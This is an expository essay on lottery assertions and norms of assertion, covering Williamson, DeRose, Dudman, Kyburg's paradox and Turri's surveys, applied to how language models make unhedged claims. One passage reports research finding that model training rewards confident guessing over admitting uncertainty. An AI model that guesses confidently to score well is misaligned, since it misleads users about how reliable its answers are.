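# Lottery assertions and statistically grounded claims by language models

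## Assertion, lotteries and how language models come to make claims

A lottery assertion is an unhedged statement made solely on the ground that it is very likely to be true. Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets and drawn one winner, and a friend who holds a ticket has not heard the result. Joan has not heard it either, but she tells the friend, "Your ticket lost," because the ticket had only a one in a million chance of winning. Peter tells the friend the same thing after checking the ticket against the winning number in the morning paper. Joan's statement is odd in a way that Peter's is not, because she relies only on probability.

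Many people feel that Joan has overstepped and Peter has not. If the friend learned how Joan reached her conclusion, he could fairly reply that she doesn't know the ticket lost. Making the lottery bigger doesn't seem to make her claim more acceptable, though it would have been fine to hedge and say "Your ticket almost certainly lost." But Benton mentions in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* that even some philosophers who think assertion requires knowledge, including John Turri, have no strong reaction to lottery cases.

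Joan is missing something that a higher probability of being right would not supply. Peter is more likely than she is to be right about this ticket, since he has the same odds and the paper as well. But suppose the paper misprints one football score in ten thousand, and Peter reads a score aloud from the sports page. He is now a hundred times more likely to be wrong than Joan was, and nobody minds. Dana Nelkin makes a similar comparison in her chapter of Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*. She has booked a flight and rationally believes that she will be in Munich next month, even though the flight could be cancelled and a ticket in a million-ticket lottery is more likely to lose than she is to get to Munich.

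Philosophers call a claim like Joan's a lottery proposition, meaning that it is very probable but supported only by the odds. The same sentence is no longer a lottery proposition for Joan once she reads the result. The puzzle is relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they give unqualified answers to many kinds of questions and learned to do so from statistical patterns in text.

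### What a speaker needs in order to assert

To assert something is to state it as true without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry describes it as claiming that something is the case. People usually do this with a plain declarative sentence, such as "There is beer in the fridge." A model's unqualified answers have the same form, so we can call them assertions too, while leaving open whether a model can assert in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss that question for AI systems generally in *Making AI Intelligible*.

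A norm of assertion is a rule about the standing a speaker must have toward a claim in order to assert it properly. Manners and morals are a separate matter. Someone who blurts out a friend's secret may satisfy the norm perfectly, and someone who lies to save a life breaks it for an excellent reason. Philosophers have proposed several such rules:

- The truth norm, which Matthew Weiner defends: assert only what is true.
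- The belief norm, which Kent Bach defends: assert only what you believe.
- The justified-belief norm, which Jonathan Kvanvig defends: assert only what you believe with good justification.
- The high-probability norm: assert something only if its probability on your evidence exceeds a fixed threshold below 1, such as 0.99.
- The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends: assert only what you know.
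- The certainty norm, which Jason Stanley proposes: assert only what you know on evidence of the strongest kind.

The boundaries between these are less neat than they look in the list. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey, for instance, require only that a claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. On Frank Jackson's well-known account, a claim becomes more assertable as it becomes more probable, with no threshold.

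The belief norm and the high-probability norm permit Joan's remark, because she believes it and its probability clears any threshold that people would use in practice. The truth norm also permits it if the ticket did lose. The knowledge norm forbids it if, as most philosophers think, Joan doesn't know that the ticket lost, and the certainty norm then forbids it too. The justified-belief norm might permit or forbid it, because philosophers disagree about whether long odds alone justify outright belief. Defenders of the knowledge norm count the apparent wrongness of Joan's remark as evidence for their view, but they also draw on a good deal of other evidence about conversation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out.

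Knowledge requires truth. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even if they feel sure and read it in a respectable book, because the capital is Canberra. The knowledge norm therefore forbids all false assertions, including those the speaker had good reason to believe.

That sounds harsh, and the usual defence is to separate breaking a norm from deserving blame for it. Suppose the paper has misprinted the winning number and the friend's ticket actually won. Peter, who read the page correctly, says that it lost. He has broken the knowledge norm, since what he said is false, but he reasonably thought that he was keeping it, which excuses him. Williamson calls such an assertion impermissible but reasonable. Keith DeRose similarly distinguishes primary propriety, which depends on whether the speaker actually met the norm, from secondary propriety, which depends on whether the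 speaker had reason to think so. The reverse can also happen. If someone tries to deceive the friend by saying that the ticket lost, and by luck it did, the speaker has kept the truth norm but deserves no credit.

Critics find this too convenient. They argue that if reasonably believing you meet the standard is enough to make speaking all right, then reasonable belief ought to be the standard, and the talk of excuses only protects a rule that gives the wrong answer. Benton replies with experiments by Turri and Peter Blouw, who described people breaking a rule by accident and asked participants whether they had broken it. Roughly half said no, even though the story made clear that the rule had been broken. When asked whether the person had "unintentionally" broken the rule, participants said yes. People seem reluctant to report a breach when the report sounds like an accusation. That weakens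 arguments from "Peter did nothing blameworthy" to "Peter broke no rule", although it doesn't show that knowledge is the standard.

Peter's excuse is that a misprint fooled him. It doesn't obviously apply to Joan, who hasn't been fooled and can see that her only evidence is the odds.

### Kyburg's lottery paradox

Lotteries had already raised a different problem in philosophy. In 1961 Henry Kyburg pointed out that two natural rules about rational belief conflict. The first is that you may accept any claim whose probability is at least 0.99. The second is that if you rationally accept two claims, you may accept them both together. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so under the first rule you may accept that it loses. By applying the second rule repeatedly, you may then accept that all 1,000 tickets lose. But you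 also accept that one of them wins, so you have accepted a contradiction.

The belief that a given ticket will lose has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, but these risks add up when the beliefs are combined. The probability that the first 10 tickets all lose is 0.99, for the first 500 it is 0.5, and for all 1,000 it is zero. Kyburg responded by giving up the step that combines the beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* entry explains. Others keep that step and give up the threshold. Douven reports that philosophers are nowhere near agreeing on which to drop.

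Kyburg's paradox is about what a person may believe and needs the whole set of tickets, whereas Joan's difficulty is about what she may say and arises with a single ticket. She hasn't contradicted herself, and she is almost certainly right. Solving the paradox doesn't automatically help her. On Kyburg's solution, she may rationally believe, of each ticket, that it lost, but we can still ask whether she should tell the friend so. Nelkin notes that plenty of people admit before the draw that they don't know a ticket will lose, but insist that believing it will is perfectly rational. Someone who holds that view and also accepts the knowledge norm will conclude that Joan should keep her reasonable belief to herself or hedge it.

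### How a language model produces a claim

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general method of training as running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. For a language model, the basic exercise is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

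Training doesn't label sentences as true or false. If writers repeat a mistake often enough, training makes the model more likely to produce it. But most of what people write about Australia's capital is correct, so a model that predicts such text well will usually name the right city.

A second round of training uses feedback. People compare answers and pick the better one, or a program checks whether code runs or a sum is correct, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, and what the graders reward shapes when it sounds sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. According to the *International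 AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, with some systems generating intermediate steps before a final answer.

When a user asks a question, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a weak model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives 0.95 to "Canberra", 0.04 to "Sydney" and 0.01 to everything else. If the system draws in proportion to these numbers, about one user in 25 will get "Sydney". Developers can also set the system to take the most probable token every time. Today's best models would give "Canberra" a probability much closer to 1, but they can still spread the probability over many names when asked about a minor official in a small town. In either case, the user sees the name but not its probability.

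Those figures are probabilities of the next piece of text, not quite the probability that the answer is true. A model might divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", which are different strings of tokens but make the same claim. Estimating the probability that the claim is true takes extra work, such as adding up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing or asking the model to state how confident it is.

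Many systems also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a collection of documents before the model answers and add what they find to the model's input. The weights don't change, but the predictions now also depend on the retrieved text. With the official lottery results in the input, the digits of the winning number become by far the most likely continuation. Without them, the model would have nothing specific to base its prediction on. This looks a lot like Peter and his newspaper. The search can still return the wrong page, or the model can misreport what the page says.

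### Base rates, statistical evidence and calibration

A base rate is how often a feature occurs in some group. If 90 of the 100 houses on a street have gas heating, the base rate of gas heating on that street is 90%.

Evidence is purely statistical when it bears on a case only through a frequency like that one. Suppose a heating salesman who has never visited the street says that number 47 has gas. His only evidence is that 90 of the 100 houses there, which include number 47, have gas. He would have the same evidence for any other house on the street, including the ten where the claim is false. A plumber who has looked at the boiler in the cellar of number 47 has evidence about that house in particular. Nelkin similarly says that the ticket holder's support for believing that the ticket will lose is "exhausted by statistical evidence".

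Calibration is agreement between probabilities and results. If a forecaster, or a model, gives 200 answers with a stated confidence of 80% and 160 of them turn out right, those answers are perfectly calibrated. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't require evidence about each individual case. The salesman could assign a 90% probability of gas to each of the hundred houses on the street and be perfectly calibrated without ever seeing a boiler. If he instead said flatly that each house has gas, ten of his statements would be false, and he wouldn't know which ten. Similarly, the friend objected to Joan's flat statement "Your ticket lost", not to her one-in-a-million probability, which was perfectly calibrated.

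When a model answers "Canberra" flatly and from memory, it is hard to tell whether it is in Joan's position or Peter's. Its weights came from the frequencies of words in text, which makes the answer look like Joan's. But people who had looked at a map or an official record wrote much of that text, and they wrote "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, much as Peter's paper normally prints a number because that number won.

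## The argument that odds are not enough for assertion

Philosophers have turned remarks like Joan's into a general argument about assertion. If it works, it refutes the high-probability norm and supports the knowledge norm. It has five steps:

1. Joan acts improperly if she says flatly "Your ticket lost" when her only ground is the odds.
2. A bigger lottery makes her statement more probable, as close to 1 as anyone likes, but doesn't make it proper.
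3. So no probability threshold below 1 is the norm of assertion.
4. Joan does not know that the ticket lost.
5. Her lack of knowledge is the best explanation of why the remark is improper.

Someone who accepts all five will conclude that proper assertion requires knowledge, but someone who accepts only the first three can still argue that Joan lacks something other than knowledge.

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. The high-probability norm forbids asserting what isn't probable enough, but it doesn't imply that everything probable is fine to assert. Joan might satisfy this norm and break some other rule, just as a driver can stay under the speed limit and run a red light. Her offense wouldn't show that there is no speed limit. To reach step 3, we have to assume that assertion has one norm of its own and that Joan breaks that norm, rather than a broader rule of conversation such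 as one against misleading people. Some philosophers reject this assumption and use the broader rules to explain why lottery assertions seem odd.

### Dudman, Williamson and DeRose

Dudman (1992), in *Probability and Assertion*, defends only the first three steps. His test is to find a claim whose probability is just short of certainty and see whether people will assert it. He imagines holding a ticket in a big lottery. He agrees that the ticket probably won't win, but he disagrees if someone says that it won't, because somebody has to win and it might be him. He reacts the same way after the draw, as long as he hasn't heard the result.

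Dudman also considered a simpler argument and found it inconclusive. Some people will say "Booth almost certainly shot Lincoln" but refuse to say "Booth shot Lincoln", which suggests that being almost certain isn't enough for the flat statement. A defender of the high-probability norm can reply that the probability was high enough for the first sentence and slightly too low for the second. That reply doesn't work for lotteries, because the flat statement that a ticket will lose never becomes acceptable, however many tickets the organisers sell.

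Dudman borrows another example from the philosopher Anthony Appiah. Several urns contain coloured balls, and urn B holds a great many white ones and one black one. Someone blindfolded draws a ball from an unknown urn. Everyone Dudman consulted said that we can't say "If this ball is from urn B, it is white." They agreed that such a ball would almost certainly be white, but thought that anyone who left out that qualification was ignoring the black ball. They also thought that doubling the number of white balls would make no difference. No prize depends on the ball, so hopes of getting rich can't explain their answer. However, Dudman doesn't report how many people he asked, and the sentence is a conditional rather than a plain claim like Joan's.

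Dudman concluded that flat assertion requires that there be no possibility to the contrary, and "mere probability" leaves such a possibility open. He deliberately kept belief and knowledge out of the argument because the view he was attacking links assertion directly to probability.

Timothy Williamson argues that one should assert only what one knows. His 1996 paper *Knowing and asserting* looks for the rule that defines assertion, as the rules of a game define that game. In his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he imagines telling you that your ticket did not win without mentioning that he is relying on the odds. When you later find out, you are entitled to some resentment, however many tickets there were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Williamson's knowledge norm as a condition on having the authority to assert, and compares breaking it to giving a command without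 authority. A passer-by who orders a platoon to take cover may be giving excellent advice, but he has no right to give orders. Similarly, Joan's remark could be true and useful even though she lacked the authority to make it.

DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, starts with a lottery of 20 million tickets. He thinks you may say that your own ticket is probably a loser, that it is all but certain to be one, or even that it is "quite certain" to be one, but you may not simply say "It's a loser." His working hypothesis is that people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and you don't seem to know that your ticket lost. On this account Joan gives a false impression of herself, whereas on Williamson's she breaks a rule. DeRose's argument also doesn't need the full claim in step 4, because he sets out to explain only why ticket holders seem not to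 know, and leaves open whether they really don't.

### How many tickets it takes

For step 2, consider a fair lottery with N tickets and one winner. Each ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/N, which exceeds a threshold t when 1/N is less than 1 − t, or equivalently, when N is greater than 1/(1 − t).

If the threshold t is 0.99, 1/(1 − t) is 100, so 101 tickets are enough. Each ticket then has a probability of 100/101, or about 0.9901, of losing, so the norm permits Joan to say of any ticket in a village raffle that it lost. Raising the threshold to 0.999 only increases the number of tickets needed to 1,001.

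In DeRose's lottery, each ticket has a 0.99999995 probability of losing (1 − 1/20,000,000), so the lottery is a counterexample to any version of the norm with a threshold below that number. If a defender of the norm sets the threshold at exactly that number, a lottery with one more ticket is a counterexample.

Very high thresholds also forbid too much. The football score that Peter reads out has a 0.9999 probability of being right, so the threshold must be below 0.9999 to permit his assertion. But it must be at least 0.999999 to forbid Joan's remark about her million-ticket lottery, so no threshold can do both. This comparison doesn't require lotteries of unlimited size. It also counts against Frank Jackson's account, which has no threshold but implies that Joan's remark should be more acceptable than Peter's.

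### Requiring a probability of 1

The argument does not refute a norm that requires a probability of 1. Each ticket has some chance of winning, however many the organisers sell, so this norm would always forbid Joan's remark.

Requiring a probability of 1 for assertion seems to forbid nearly everything else people say. "There is beer in the fridge" doesn't have a probability of 1 if a housemate might have drunk it. Appiah raised a more dramatic version of this difficulty, which is that quantum theory gives some tiny probability to the sun's not rising tomorrow and to the failure of many other ordinary expectations. If people never assent to anything with a probability below 1, it is hard to explain why they say so much about the world.

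Dudman replied that the physics may well assign such a probability, but that someone who says "The sun will rise tomorrow" need not be thinking about probability. He accepted that we can be wrong about anything we say, but denied that we could ever put a figure on this general fallibility. In his view, a flat statement is improper when the thought behind it comes down to a probability, as it does for Joan but not for most people talking about sunrise.

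This is a fair answer for speakers who have no figures in mind. It is less convincing for Peter once he learns how often his paper misprints scores, because DeRose's own newspaper examples suggest that he can still read the scores aloud without anyone objecting.

Williamson deals with the problem differently, by counting everything a person knows as part of that person's evidence. Anything the person knows therefore has a probability of 1 on that evidence. If Peter knows from the paper that the ticket lost, "The ticket lost" has a probability of 1 for him, but not for Joan. A norm requiring probability 1 would then permit Peter's remark and forbid hers. But this probability no longer measures how often sources like Peter's newspaper get things wrong. We have to settle whether Peter knows before we can work out the probability, so the probability can't replace knowledge as the standard.

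### Why Joan seems not to know

Most philosophers find it obvious that Joan doesn't know. In *Knowledge and Lotteries*, John Hawthorne (2004) suggests that this reaction might come from what he calls parity reasoning. Suppose that the lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Joan has equally good grounds for thinking of each ticket that it lost, so if she can know that a particular ticket lost, she can know it of each ticket. But one ticket won, and nobody can know something false, so she can't know it of each. Therefore, she doesn't know it of any.

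A critic can reply that equal grounds don't guarantee equal knowledge, since knowledge also requires truth. Perhaps Joan knows that the 999 losing tickets lost and is mistaken only about the winner. Suppose a woman remembers the birthdays of 200 colleagues but has one wrong. She trusts her memory of each equally, yet most of us would say that she knows 199 birthdays, not that she knows none. A defender of parity reasoning will answer that Joan can tell in advance that one of her thousand claims is false, while the woman doesn't know that she has made a mistake. That difference is real, but if somebody told the woman that one birthday was wrong without saying which, it isn't clear that she would stop knowing all the others. Parity reasoning therefore makes it awkward to say that Joan knows, without proving that she doesn't.

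DeRose describes a lottery that causes further difficulty. A billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number at random from 100 million. If the number matches a ticket, its holder gets a fortune, and otherwise nobody wins. If you hold a ticket, your chance of having won is one in 100 million, and the chance that anyone won is one in 100. Joan could therefore say of each of the million tickets that it lost, and she would probably be right every time. DeRose thinks that you still don't know that you lost and can't flatly say so.

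To handle this case, parity reasoning needs an extra step that joins many separate claims into one. If Joan knew of each ticket that it lost, she could use this step to conclude that nobody won. But that conclusion has a probability of only 0.99, and she doesn't seem to know it. Henry Kyburg gave up a similar step for rational acceptance to escape his lottery paradox, and someone who agrees with him might reject it for knowledge as well.

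Denying that Joan knows also creates a problem, which Hawthorne's book is largely about. People think they know many ordinary things that couldn't be true if they had just won a lottery. In one of DeRose's examples, a man with a lottery ticket owes a friend more than he could repay this year without winning. If the friend asks whether he'll be able to pay by the end of the year, he can simply say "No." But if he won't be able to pay, then his ticket lost. This follows so obviously that it is hard to hold that he knows he won't be able to pay but doesn't know that his ticket lost. If we deny that he knows his ticket lost, we come under pressure to deny that he knows he'll still be in debt, and we could have to deny a good deal of other everyday knowledge for the same reason.

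Hawthorne offered parity reasoning partly as a description of how people reason. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, objects that Hawthorne gives no evidence that people reason this way, and that nobody can detect such a process just by reflecting. The same objection applies to claims about what "we" would say about Joan. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore asked people who don't study philosophy about lottery stories.

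### Do ordinary people say that she knows?

*Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries* (Turri and Friedman, 2013) reports five online experiments. In the first, 45 people read about Lois, who turns down a lottery ticket at a shop by saying that she isn't going to buy a losing ticket. The story says that the ticket was a loser. Asked whether Lois "knows" or "only believes" that it is a loser, 91% chose "only believes". But 80% said that she was justified in believing it. Lois never mentions the odds, so the story is only a rough match for Joan's situation.

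The second experiment was much closer. The researchers divided 143 people among three stories about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket lost:

- In one story she has missed the news and relies on the fact that a ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. Only 20% said that she knows.
- In another she has watched a newscaster announce a different number, and 80% said that she knows.
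- In the third she has also watched the news, but recalls that a newscaster has a one in ten million chance of misreporting the number. Here 66% said that she knows.

Ellen has the same stated chance of being wrong in the first and third stories, and about nine in ten readers of each agreed there was some chance her ticket had won. But their answers about knowledge differed greatly between the two stories. This supports the claim that Joan doesn't know, and it suggests that people don't use a probability threshold to decide what someone knows.

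In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) tested whether longer odds change people's judgments about lotteries. They recruited 500 people online for two surveys and kept 437 after comprehension and other checks. In one survey, Harry believed correctly that his ticket had lost, and participants said whether he knew it and whether he was justified in believing it. One group began with a raffle in which he had a one in 10,000 chance of winning. The other began with a "universal lottery" in which his chance was one in 10^80, where 10^80 is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

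In the raffle case, 14% of participants said that Harry knew, compared with 17% in the universal lottery case, which is not a significant difference. The share who thought his belief justified rose from 82% to 97%. Philosophers had claimed that no odds are long enough for knowledge, and most participants seem to agree. With only about 80 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small effect, but not a large increase in the share who said he knew. The result surprised the researchers, because their students had tended to change their minds when they heard extreme odds. The researchers now suspect that they had unintentionally influenced the students.

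Ebert and colleagues also checked whether people call lottery beliefs justified only because they confuse "the ticket lost" with "the ticket very likely lost". The philosopher Jonathan Sutton had suggested this in defending his view that beliefs based only on the odds aren't justified. In the other survey, where the chance of winning was one in 14 million, some participants first answered a question about the belief that the ticket had very likely lost. If Sutton were right, this should have made them stricter about the belief that the ticket had lost. Across all the stories, they called that belief justified in 88% of their answers, compared with 90% for people who hadn't seen the earlier question. When the only evidence was the odds, the figures were 82% and 84%.

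So people largely agree with philosophers about standard lottery tickets, but it is less clear that they object to knowledge from odds in general. Turri and Friedman suspected that "You never know" is partly a stock phrase about lotteries, reinforced by advertising such as the New York State lottery's slogan "Hey, you never know". To test this, they gave 242 people a story about Abigail, whose neighbour, a statistician, hands her a ten-dollar bill. He tells her that its serial number is 99.999999% certain not to be this week's winning lottery number or, in another version, Barack Obama's mobile number. Abigail then flatly says that it isn't, and she is right. Half of the participants said that she knew the number wouldn't win, and 63% said that she knew it wasn't Obama's.

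Both figures are far above the 20% for Ellen's ticket, although the only evidence in every case was the odds. In a follow-up with 200 people, the statistician said that the serial number was as likely to be Brad Pitt's phone number as to win the lottery. 35% said that Abigail knew it wouldn't win, and 49% that she knew it wasn't Pitt's. The stock phrase may account for the gap between lotteries and phone numbers, but it doesn't explain why people were so much more willing to attribute knowledge about a banknote's serial number than about an ordinary ticket. Turri and Friedman leave that question open.

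Other details of the stories matter too. In some versions the ticket holder learns from a news report that the mafia has rigged the draw, so that an ordinary ticket has almost no chance. Turri and Friedman found that 14% credited her with knowledge, compared with 27% for a normal lottery, though the difference wasn't significant. Ebert and colleagues report that Friedman and Turri's *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* (2015) found the opposite, with 35% for a rigged lottery and 14% for a normal one. Ebert and colleagues' own figures were 24% and 16%. The experiments therefore support step 4 well for someone in Joan's position, but a philosopher who wants to extend it to every claim based on a statistic can't count on ordinary speakers to agree.

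### Do they think that she should say it?

All these questions were about knowledge and justification. Step 1 is about what Joan may say, and Turri's 2016 experiment asked about that more directly. It had 209 participants, and each read one of four stories about Janice. In two of them, someone asks her whether her lottery ticket is a loser. In the others, the question is whether her French beret contains lidinium fibres. Janice either learns that 99% of all such items have the feature, or does an analysis showing that her own item is 99% likely to have it. Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint, and then estimated how likely it was that the item had the feature. Their average answers were:

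| What Janice learns | She knows | She should say so | She has good evidence | It's true | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of all lottery tickets lose | 3.24 | 3.84 | 5.52 | 3.58 | 98.2% |
| Her ticket's numbers are 99% likely to lose | 4.62 | 5.06 | 5.81 | 4.51 | 98.0% |
| 99% of all French berets contain lidinium | 4.75 | 5.58 | 6.15 | 4.96 | 95.7% |
| Her beret is 99% likely to contain lidinium | 5.55 | 6.00 | 6.27 | 5.88 | 97.5% |

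The top row is the closest to Joan's case, and it gives step 1 rather weak support. The average of 3.84 is slightly below the midpoint, but with 50 participants and answers this spread out, we can't distinguish it from a neutral view. Participants didn't clearly lean either way on whether Janice should say that her ticket is a loser.

They were much happier for her to make the claim about the beret, even when she had only the figure for berets in general. That is awkward for anyone who thinks a flat claim is always improper when it rests on a base rate. But readers may have assumed that berets contain lidinium because of how manufacturers make them, which would explain the 99% figure in a way that has no equivalent for lottery tickets. We can't tell from Turri's questions whether they did.

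The column for "It's true" may be better evidence for step 1 than the direct question. Turri's story, unlike most of the earlier ones, didn't reveal whether the ticket had lost, so participants were in much the same position as Joan. They put the chance that it was a loser at about 98%, but on average they wouldn't agree that it's true that the ticket is a loser. Agreeing with that statement is close to making the flat claim oneself. Their reluctance looks a lot like that of Dudman, who accepted that his ticket probably wouldn't win but refused to say that it wouldn't.

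Together, the studies show that people don't treat "knows", "is justified in believing" and "should say" alike. Most think that someone who relies on long odds has a justified belief, and more think so as the odds get longer. Far fewer think that the person knows, and longer odds don't seem to increase their number. In Turri's experiment, "should say" followed "knows" more closely than it followed the quality of the evidence. When he analysed all the ratings together, only two helped to predict whether people said Janice knew: whether they thought the claim was true and whether they thought she should make it. Their ratings of her evidence and their estimates of the likelihood did not improve the prediction.

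That is what we would expect if people follow the knowledge norm, but it doesn't show that a lack of knowledge is what makes a remark improper. People might decide first that Janice shouldn't speak and then be unwilling to say that she knows. Turri, Friedman and Keefner, in *Knowledge Central* (2017), faced the same problem when they studied actions rather than assertions. They gave each of 302 people one of three stories. In one, a taxi had destroyed a man's rose garden, and jurors learned either that 80% of the cabs on the road were Blue Cabs or that this particular cab was 80% likely to be a Blue Cab.

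Both groups put the probability that a Blue Cab did it at a little under 80%. But those who read about this particular cab were more willing to say that the jurors knew a Blue Cab had done it (4.02 against 2.96 on the same seven-point scale) and that they should make the company pay (4.55 against 3.61). A statistical analysis suggested that people's views about what the jurors knew explained the difference in their views about what the jurors should do. When the researchers instead asked 304 new people whether the jurors were "certain", the answers didn't explain that difference. This fits step 5, because knowledge seems to matter to people in a way that confidence doesn't. But the researchers acknowledge that the data fit nearly as well if people first decide what the jurors should do and then decide what they knew.

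Asking what someone "should say" is also a problem, because "should" can express a duty or mean only that something would serve a person's purposes, as Reuter and Brössel (2018) point out in *No Knowledge Required*. Their example comes from an earlier experiment of Turri's about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. A guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex. The inventory lists it, but this is one of the rare cases where the inventory is wrong. Most participants said that Maria shouldn't tell the guest she has the watch, and Turri took this as evidence that false assertions break the norm. Reuter and Brössel reply that participants may have meant only that this answer wouldn't serve Maria's aim of telling the truth. They think researchers should ask whether she is permitted to say it, and they conclude from their own experiments that justified belief is enough for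 assertion.

Maria's inventory isn't a lottery, but the same doubt applies to Janice's ticket. If people let speakers assert whatever they justifiably believe, then most ought to permit Joan's remark, since large majorities think that beliefs like hers are justified. And those who said that Janice shouldn't call her ticket a loser may have thought only that she should check the winning numbers first, not that she would be breaking a rule.

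## What evidence of long odds lacks

Joan is less likely to be wrong about the ticket than Peter is about a football score he reads out from his newspaper, but only Joan needs to add "almost certainly". Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, traces this puzzle to a 1968 paper by Gilbert Harman.

DeRose sets up the puzzle with a basketball game. Your only source is the morning newspaper, which lists "Knicks 83, at Bulls 95" under yesterday's results. The newspaper DeRose reads has printed a score the wrong way round several times, and he thinks a mistake in this one is quite a bit more likely than your holding the winning ticket in a lottery with 20 million tickets. If someone asks whether the Bulls won, you can still say "Yes, they did."

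### Answers that don't work

Probably nobody won DeRose's billionaire lottery, yet you still can't say flatly that you lost. This counts against the common first thought that you can't say so because somebody has to win a lottery, and so a ticket just like yours won.

DeRose also has a case in which one copy of your newspaper really is wrong. The newspaper adopts a new way of checking and printing scores that makes it more accurate overall, but one copy of each edition lists every winner as the loser. Over a million copies are printed, and the distributors can't easily tell which one is bad. DeRose would still answer "Yes, they did" about the Bulls, and he would be shocked if other readers became more guarded because their paper had become more reliable. He didn't test this, but it fits the answers that Turri and Friedman got about Ellen and the fallible newscaster.

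The prize doesn't explain the difference either. DeRose imagines that one copy of the Houston phone book contains a single letter in a different ink. Nobody cares which copy it is, but you still don't seem to know that it isn't yours.

A more serious suggestion is that Joan's reasons are statistical and Peter's aren't. Joan thinks that only one ticket in a million won, so this one probably lost. Peter thinks that it's true because it's in the paper. Dudman similarly wrote that "mere probability" rules out flat assertion.

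DeRose replies that this leaves the interesting part unexplained. If avoiding statistics were enough, Joan could tell herself "It's a Super Lotto ticket, for heaven's sake, so it lost" and then assert it. But that doesn't work, and she seems unable to ignore the odds. Peter, however, can think about statistics as much as he likes and still make his claim. DeRose himself often reports a score while aware of his newspaper's past mistakes.

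He then has the two speakers discuss the odds. She reminds him that newspapers sometimes make mistakes, that his grounds are only probabilistic, and that the chance of an error is too low to be worth considering. When she then asks whether the Bulls won, "Yes, they won" is still a good answer. If they had the same conversation about lottery tickets, he still couldn't say "I lost."

Joan's evidence is still purely statistical, while Peter has a printed score for this particular game. But it is hard to explain why this difference matters when Peter, even with the printed score, is more likely to be wrong than Joan.

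### Relevant alternatives

Stewart Cohen built the appeal to statistics into a relevant alternatives theory of knowledge. An alternative to a claim is a way it could be false, and these theories hold that you can know the claim while some alternatives remain open, as long as none of those is relevant. In Cohen's version, as DeRose describes it, you know a claim if you believe it, it is true and it has no relevant alternative. A chance of error can become relevant by being salient, meaning that people have noticed it. Joan's reason, that 999,999 tickets in a million lost, calls attention to the one that won, while "I read it in the paper" doesn't call attention to misprints.

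The spoken exchange about newspapers is a problem for this theory, because it makes the possibility of a misprint as salient as it could be, and the flat answer is still acceptable. Cohen could reply that the possibility stops being relevant once the speakers agree that it isn't worth considering. But speakers can also agree that the possibility of winning the lottery isn't worth considering, and the ticket holder still can't properly assert that the ticket is a loser.

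David Lewis appealed to resemblance as well as salience. On his account, you can't properly ignore a possibility that closely resembles what actually happened, and your number coming up closely resembles some other number coming up. DeRose responds with a lottery machine that has a 99% chance of picking no ball. If it does pick one, one of a million ticket holders wins. The machine probably picked nothing, which doesn't much resemble your winning, but you still don't seem to know that you lost.

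McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, proposes another theory of this kind, the Non-Destabilizing Alternatives Theory. It is meant to explain what is wrong with "My ticket lost" while permitting "My car is in the driveway," even though someone could have stolen the car. All these theories need a rule for deciding which alternatives count, because stipulating that winning counts and car theft doesn't would only restate our reactions.

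### Sensitivity

DeRose answers that Joan would believe the ticket had lost even if it had won, because she would have the same odds and reach the same conclusion. If the Bulls had lost, the paper would almost certainly have printed that, and Peter would have believed it. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false, so Peter's belief is sensitive and Joan's isn't.

DeRose calls this the Subjunctive Conditionals Account, after the grammatical term for sentences about what would have happened. On this account, we tend to deny that people know something when we think they would believe it even if it were false. This also explains why we tend to say Joan knows she lost once she hears the winning number on the radio, even though announcers make mistakes. If her ticket had won, she would have heard its number and would not believe she had lost.

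Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes two inspectors who make the same claim about the same widget, at a factory with a known defect rate of exactly one in a thousand. One inspector plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without looking, so he is wrong once in a thousand. The other carefully tests each widget with a detector, but human error and other disturbances make her wrong three times in a thousand. If a particular widget were defective, he would still believe it was fine and she wouldn't. Adler thinks only she can say flatly that it is free of defects.

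The most serious objection is that requiring sensitivity for knowledge conflicts with the principle stated in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*: if you know one thing and competently deduce another from it, without losing your knowledge of the first, you know the second as well. Consider the newspaper lottery again. Your belief that the Bulls won is sensitive. Your belief that you don't have the reversed copy is not, because you would still believe it if you had the reversed copy. But if the Bulls won, as your copy reports, then your copy isn't reversed. If knowledge required sensitivity, you could know that the Bulls won and be unable to know that your copy isn't reversed, even though this obviously follows.

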